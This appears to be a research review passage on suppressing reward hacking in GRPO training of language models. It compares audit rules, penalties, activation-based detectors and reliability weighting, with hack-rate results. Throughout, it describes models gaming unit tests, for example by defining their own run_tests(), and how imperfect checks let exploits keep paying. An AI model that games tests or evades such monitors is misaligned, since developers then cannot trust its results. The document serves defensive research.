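Catching half of the exploits cancels the push with the reflected reward, but with removal or the failure reward, the push stays positive until the check catches all four. If the check misses only one, that exploit becomes the group's only pass, and its advantage rises from 1.68 to 3.33 with removal or 3.75 with the failure reward.

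Giving exploits the failure reward works better when the group also contains genuine solutions. In a group with two genuine solutions, four exploits and ten failures, all six passes have an advantage of +1.25 before the correction. If the four exploits receive the failure reward, each one's advantage falls to −0.37, so the update discourages them. The reflected reward discourages them more strongly, at −1.41, but it also lowers each genuine solution's advantage from 2.56 to 1.82 and gives each failure a slightly positive advantage of 0.20.

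### How often the check must succeed

If a check catches an exploit with probability π and a caught exploit earns c, exploits earn πc + (1 − π)a on average. With centred advantages, the update favours exploits over failures until this average falls below b, which requires

π > (a − b)/(a − c)

| Reward for a caught exploit | Catch rate at which exploits stop gaining on failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
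| 0.5 | 100% |
| −0.5 | 75% |
| −2.5 | 50% |
| −11.5 | 20% |

If a developer checks a random third of the passes and gives caught exploits −2.5, exploits therefore still earn about 1.5 points on average, three times the reward for a failure. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of very large penalties, since no advantage in a group of sixteen can fall below −3.75.

### Checking the groups with the fewest passes first

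Checks can be targeted rather than random, because a check has more effect when the group contains fewer exploits. Under the reflected reward, catching a lone exploit changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, a change of 7.5. When all four exploits in a group are caught, the change is 3.4 per check. In a group with twelve exploits it is 1.1, because each exploit had little advantage to begin with.

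*Audit Where Hacks Pay* turns this into a rule. At each step, the developer sorts the groups by number of passes and checks every pass in the group with the fewest, then every pass in the next group, until the budget runs out. The budget is a fixed fraction of the batch's passes, so the number of checks falls as hacking disappears. Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on exploits among rules that check whole groups, rely only on pass counts and give every caught exploit the same fixed reward. The proof assumes that a check is never worth more in a group with more passes.

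They tested the rule on Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment, starting from a checkpoint where 24.2% of rollouts were hacks. Each run lasted 40 steps. The table gives hack rates under the strict count for the last ten steps.

| Passes checked | Reward for caught exploits | Seeds | Late hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 53.40% |
| A third, fewest-pass groups first | −2.5 | 3 | 0.00–0.16% |
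| A third, groups in random order | −2.5 | 3 | 36.33–51.68% |
| A third, single passes at random | −2.5 | 3 | 45.62–55.78% |
| All in the eight groups with fewest passes | 0.5 | 1 | 46.37% |
| All in the eight groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 1 | 0.04% |
| All | 0.5 | 3 | 1.37–21.09% |
| All | −2.5 | 3 | 0.00% |

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. It used about half as many checks as random order, whose budget grew with the number of hacks. It also nearly eliminated the wider habit of defining run_tests() in the rollout itself, which appeared in fewer than 0.4% of late rollouts, compared with 84% to 95% under random order. The share of correct programs did not differ detectably between the two orders.

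Choosing which groups to check helped only when combined with the reflected reward. With the failure reward, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes did no better than checking eight random ones (42.46%), because exploits in the unchecked groups kept their positive advantages. Hacking then spread into groups where most rollouts passed, so selecting groups by fewest passes covered fewer and fewer of the exploits.

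Checking every pass and giving caught exploits a reward of 0.5 is equivalent to training on the real test suite. Even so, up to 21% of rollouts were hacks after 40 steps. Repairing a verifier in the middle of a run may therefore not eliminate hacking immediately.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment, with a budget of 28% of passes and a reflected reward of −0.8. In the seed where they compared the two orders, late hacking was 0.08% when groups with the fewest passes came first and 50.12% when the order was random.

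All of these runs began after hacking was common, so they show that the rule can reverse established hacking. It should work at least as well on a rare exploit, though nobody has tested it from the start of training. Before training, Qwen3-4B solves about 20% of the LeetCode training problems, which gives roughly 51 passes in a batch of 256 rollouts, and checking a third of them means 17 checks. The batch has sixteen groups and therefore at most sixteen lone successes, so the rule would check them all. An early exploit on an unsolved problem would then get −3.75 instead of +3.75.

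### Smaller budgets and larger penalties

A budget of 20% of passes also suppressed hacking on LeetCode, with hack rates of 0.12% and 0.27% in two seeds. At 10%, the rule failed, with late hack rates of 40.2% and 45.0%, because the checked groups were too few to outweigh the exploits in the rest. Multiplying the change in the checked groups' advantages by 3.1 made a 10% budget sufficient, with a hack rate of 0.04% in one seed.

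Raising the penalty did not have the same effect. With −11.5 points for a caught exploit and a 10% budget, hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, then climbed to 10.2% by the end of the run. When training continued, it reached 44.9% within ten steps. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which −11.5 and −2.5 produce the same advantages in a group of exploits and failures.

The budget needed also depends on how far hacking has progressed. When training started from step 120 of the unaudited run instead of step 80, a 20% budget left a hacking rate of 31.25%, though only one pilot was run with this setup.

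### Predicting the outcome from the starting state

Li and colleagues also asked whether the advantages at the start of a run predict how much the model hacks at the end. For each design, they took about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint and added up the advantages that exploits would receive. A negative total predicted a final hacking rate below 2%, and a positive total predicted a rate of 10% or more.

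The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 with predictions recorded in advance. The three misses among those 16 ended between the two thresholds, at 2.19%, 3.44% and 7.9%. The other three misses used a penalty of −11.5 with random checks on 40% of passes. In two of these runs, the total was barely negative (−0.002) and hacking persisted.

This is good evidence that the sign of the total matters, but many of the 39 runs repeat the same few designs with different seeds. Li and colleagues have not compared the method with a simpler predictor. The count also excludes the designs in which caught exploits received the failure reward.

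The size of the total poorly predicted how much hacking remained. Throughout training, a more elaborate rule that could check part of a group made the total more negative than the fewest-pass rule did. But in the pilot from step 120, it ended with 47.81% hacking, compared with 31.25% for the fewest-pass rule. The researchers could not identify the cause, but they found that when only some of several similar exploits in a group receive the penalty, the choice of which ones adds a lot of noise to the update.

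Noise also mattered in Countdown-Code. One alternative checks passes at random and enlarges each correction to make up for the exploits it misses. When 28% of passes are checked, a caught exploit gets a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8, which gives exploits the same average reward as checking every pass. Without division by the standard deviation, this method suppressed hacking, but the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer test problems than those trained with the fewest-pass rule. Checking every pass gave about the same accuracy as the fewest-pass rule, which used 28% as many checks, so the accuracy loss came from the randomness of the corrections, not their average.

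With the division, the enlarged corrections mostly fail, which explains the 19.06% hack rate reported earlier for this method. If a group has four failures and four exploits, and one exploit is caught, that exploit gets −2.42. The three missed exploits get +0.59 each, more than the +0.17 each failure gets.

### Penalties compared with removal

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared penalizing caught exploits with removing them. They applied each method from the start of training, when hacks were still rare. The penalty cancelled the 3 points for passing, so a caught exploit kept only the 0.5 points for format, the same score as a failure. Removal, which they call screening, left caught rollouts out of the update. They ran each combination of method and detector three times.

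With a perfect detector, both methods worked. The penalty kept hacking at about 0%, while under removal it rose slowly to 0.9%. The rise is surprising because no exploit contributed to any update. It probably happened because correct programs that defined their own run_tests() stayed in the batch and kept reinforcing that habit. Removing an exploit does nothing to counter this, whereas penalizing it discourages the habit whenever a genuine solution passes in the same group.

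Li and colleagues used the same failure reward and checked every pass, but up to 21% hacking remained in their runs. The difference suggests that hacking is easier to prevent than to undo. But their runs were also much shorter, at 40 steps instead of 200, and used a lower learning rate.

Imperfect detection exposed the weakness of the failure reward. In one run with a detector that was right 90% of the time, hacking broke out and exploits settled at an average reward of

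0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is more than the 0.5 for a failure, so training still favoured exploits on problems the model could not solve. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average to −0.1. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* estimates that an honest attempt earned about 1.25 under such a detector when the model solved 35% of problems. Exploits therefore earn more than honest attempts mainly on hard problems, and the paper found that adding easier ones reduced hacking.

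Across all the detectors in *Steering RL Training*, removal failed more often than a penalty: hacking rose above 20% in four runs with removal and in one with a penalty. In one of the failed removal runs, the detector removed more than half of the rollouts, and the exploits it missed came to dominate the rest of the batch. The table for the group of four exploits shows the same effect on a small scale.

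False alarms hurt training under both methods, because removing honest rollouts shrinks the batch and penalizing them teaches the model to avoid sound code. Removal seems to do less damage, since at equal detector accuracy, models trained with it solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. However, it is less effective against exploits.

A reflected reward would make false alarms more harmful. If a detector wrongly flags the only genuine solution in a group, the failure reward sets every advantage to zero, which wastes that solution. The reflected reward gives it an advantage of −3.75, the most negative that GRPO can assign. The fewest-pass rule puts these groups first in line for checking, so it depends on a check that rarely mistakes a rare solution for an exploit. A policy may also adapt to an imperfect detector, so the detector's accuracy before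 training can overstate the protection it gives.

### Using the model's internal signals

Wu and Tang look for signs of cheating in the model's internal activations instead of running a stronger check. They wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, one about gaming a measure and the other about doing the job properly. They took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction, then scored each rollout by how far its activations pointed that way. In the LeetCode environment, this score separated hacks from other rollouts almost perfectly.

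Before GRPO computes the advantages, Advantage Modification lowers the reward of every rollout whose score is above the group's average. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds that average. The additive version subtracts αz from the reward, and the multiplicative version multiplies the reward by 1 − α/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant α sets the strength of the reduction and was 2 in the main experiments.

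| Hack rate after training | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The multiplicative version also restored much of the models' ability to solve problems honestly. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of problems, compared with 1.2% when trained with no countermeasure and 15.2% when trained without the loophole.

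At α = 2, the multiplicative version of Wu and Tang's method reverses the sign of suspicious rewards, though they describe it as discounting them. The multiplier is negative for any above-average score, so an exploit with z = 1 receives −1.6 instead of 3.5. At α = 1, the same exploit receives 0.9, which is still more than a failure receives. This would explain why Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when they raised α from 1 to 2.

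The additive version brings an exploit below a failure only if z exceeds 1.5. If all the exploits in a group had the same score and all the other rollouts shared a different score, z would be 1.73 with four exploits in a group of sixteen, but only 1 with eight. The additive penalty would then work on rare exploits but weaken as they became more common.

As described in the paper, the method uses the activations at the last token of the prompt. This can't be right, because all rollouts in a group share the same prompt and would get the same score. The working version presumably uses activations from the answers.

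### Weighting rewards by reliability

A developer may have only a second score for each rollout, such as one from another judge. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the disagreement between the two scores into a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The weight stays at 1 while the scores roughly agree and falls quickly once the training score is much higher than the second score.

They apply the weight before computing the group's baseline. To see why, suppose fifteen rollouts earn 0 and the sixteenth earns a high reward but has a reliability of only 0.1.

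| Method | Suspicious rollout | Each other rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| Multiply the advantage by the weight afterwards | 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Use a weighted mean and standard deviation | 1.22 | −0.08 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.10 | at most 0.007 in size |

Reducing the suspicious rollout's advantage after it has been computed leaves the failures with their full negative advantages, which exist only because of a reward that the developer doesn't trust. Using a weighted mean and standard deviation fixes this only partly, because dividing by the smaller standard deviation restores much of the suspicious rollout's advantage. STAR-GRPO fits a more robust baseline and scale, then reduces the whole group's update according to its average reliability.

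STAR-GRPO's weight can shrink the update towards an exploit almost to zero but never reverses it. On a group of exploits and failures, STAR-GRPO would therefore act much like the failure reward, which keeps exploits from being reinforced but doesn't make the model unlearn them.

In their clearest test of STAR-GRPO, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with one language model scoring answers against a rubric and another providing the second opinion. A third model, not used in training, rated the answers 0.317 on average with STAR-GRPO and 0.271 with GRPO. The share of rubric points that the training judge credited and the third model did not was only slightly lower with STAR-GRPO, at 22.0% compared with 24.6%. They did not test STAR-GRPO on programs that cheat unit tests.

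The other experiment used a reward model that could be fooled by the way it read tokens. STAR-GRPO avoided GRPO's runaway scores, but it also trained on a corrected version of the score. The average weight stayed above 0.98, so the corrected score probably accounts for most of the improvement.

### Projected audit correction

Projected audit correction, proposed by Moya and colleagues, keeps the verifier's rewards unchanged and adds a second term to the update. Audits identify which accepted answers are exploits, and the developer estimates the direction in parameter space that makes those exploits less likely. Using that direction unmodified could also suppress genuine solutions, because they share parameters with the exploits. The method therefore removes the component of the direction that lies along the reward gradient.

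After this projection, the correction doesn't change how fast the total probability of passing rises, at least for a very small step. Every passing answer is either an exploit or a genuine solution, so whatever probability the correction takes from exploits goes to genuine solutions. Moya and colleagues prove that exploits become rarer and genuine solutions more common if the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards exploits and the audits cover the exploits the model produces.

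In their digit-replacement task, GRPO alone left only 2.2% of answers correct. The correction raised this to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. These are averages over five seeds, but the model started with as many correct answers as exploits.

The projection is a weakness when the model can pass a set of problems only by cheating. In that case, the direction that makes exploits more likely is the reward gradient itself, so the projection would remove the entire correction.

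Li and colleagues tried the correction in Countdown-Code. The original version made the model collapse within one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer, and the proof no longer applies. With random checks on 28% of passes, hacking rose to 64.80%. Without the projection, it ended at 15.20%, and the fewest-pass rule reduced it to 0.08% with fewer checks. Each figure comes from one seed. They point out that the method still gives exploits the full reward, so every GRPO step reinforces them, and the projection prevents the correction from directly opposing that reinforcement.
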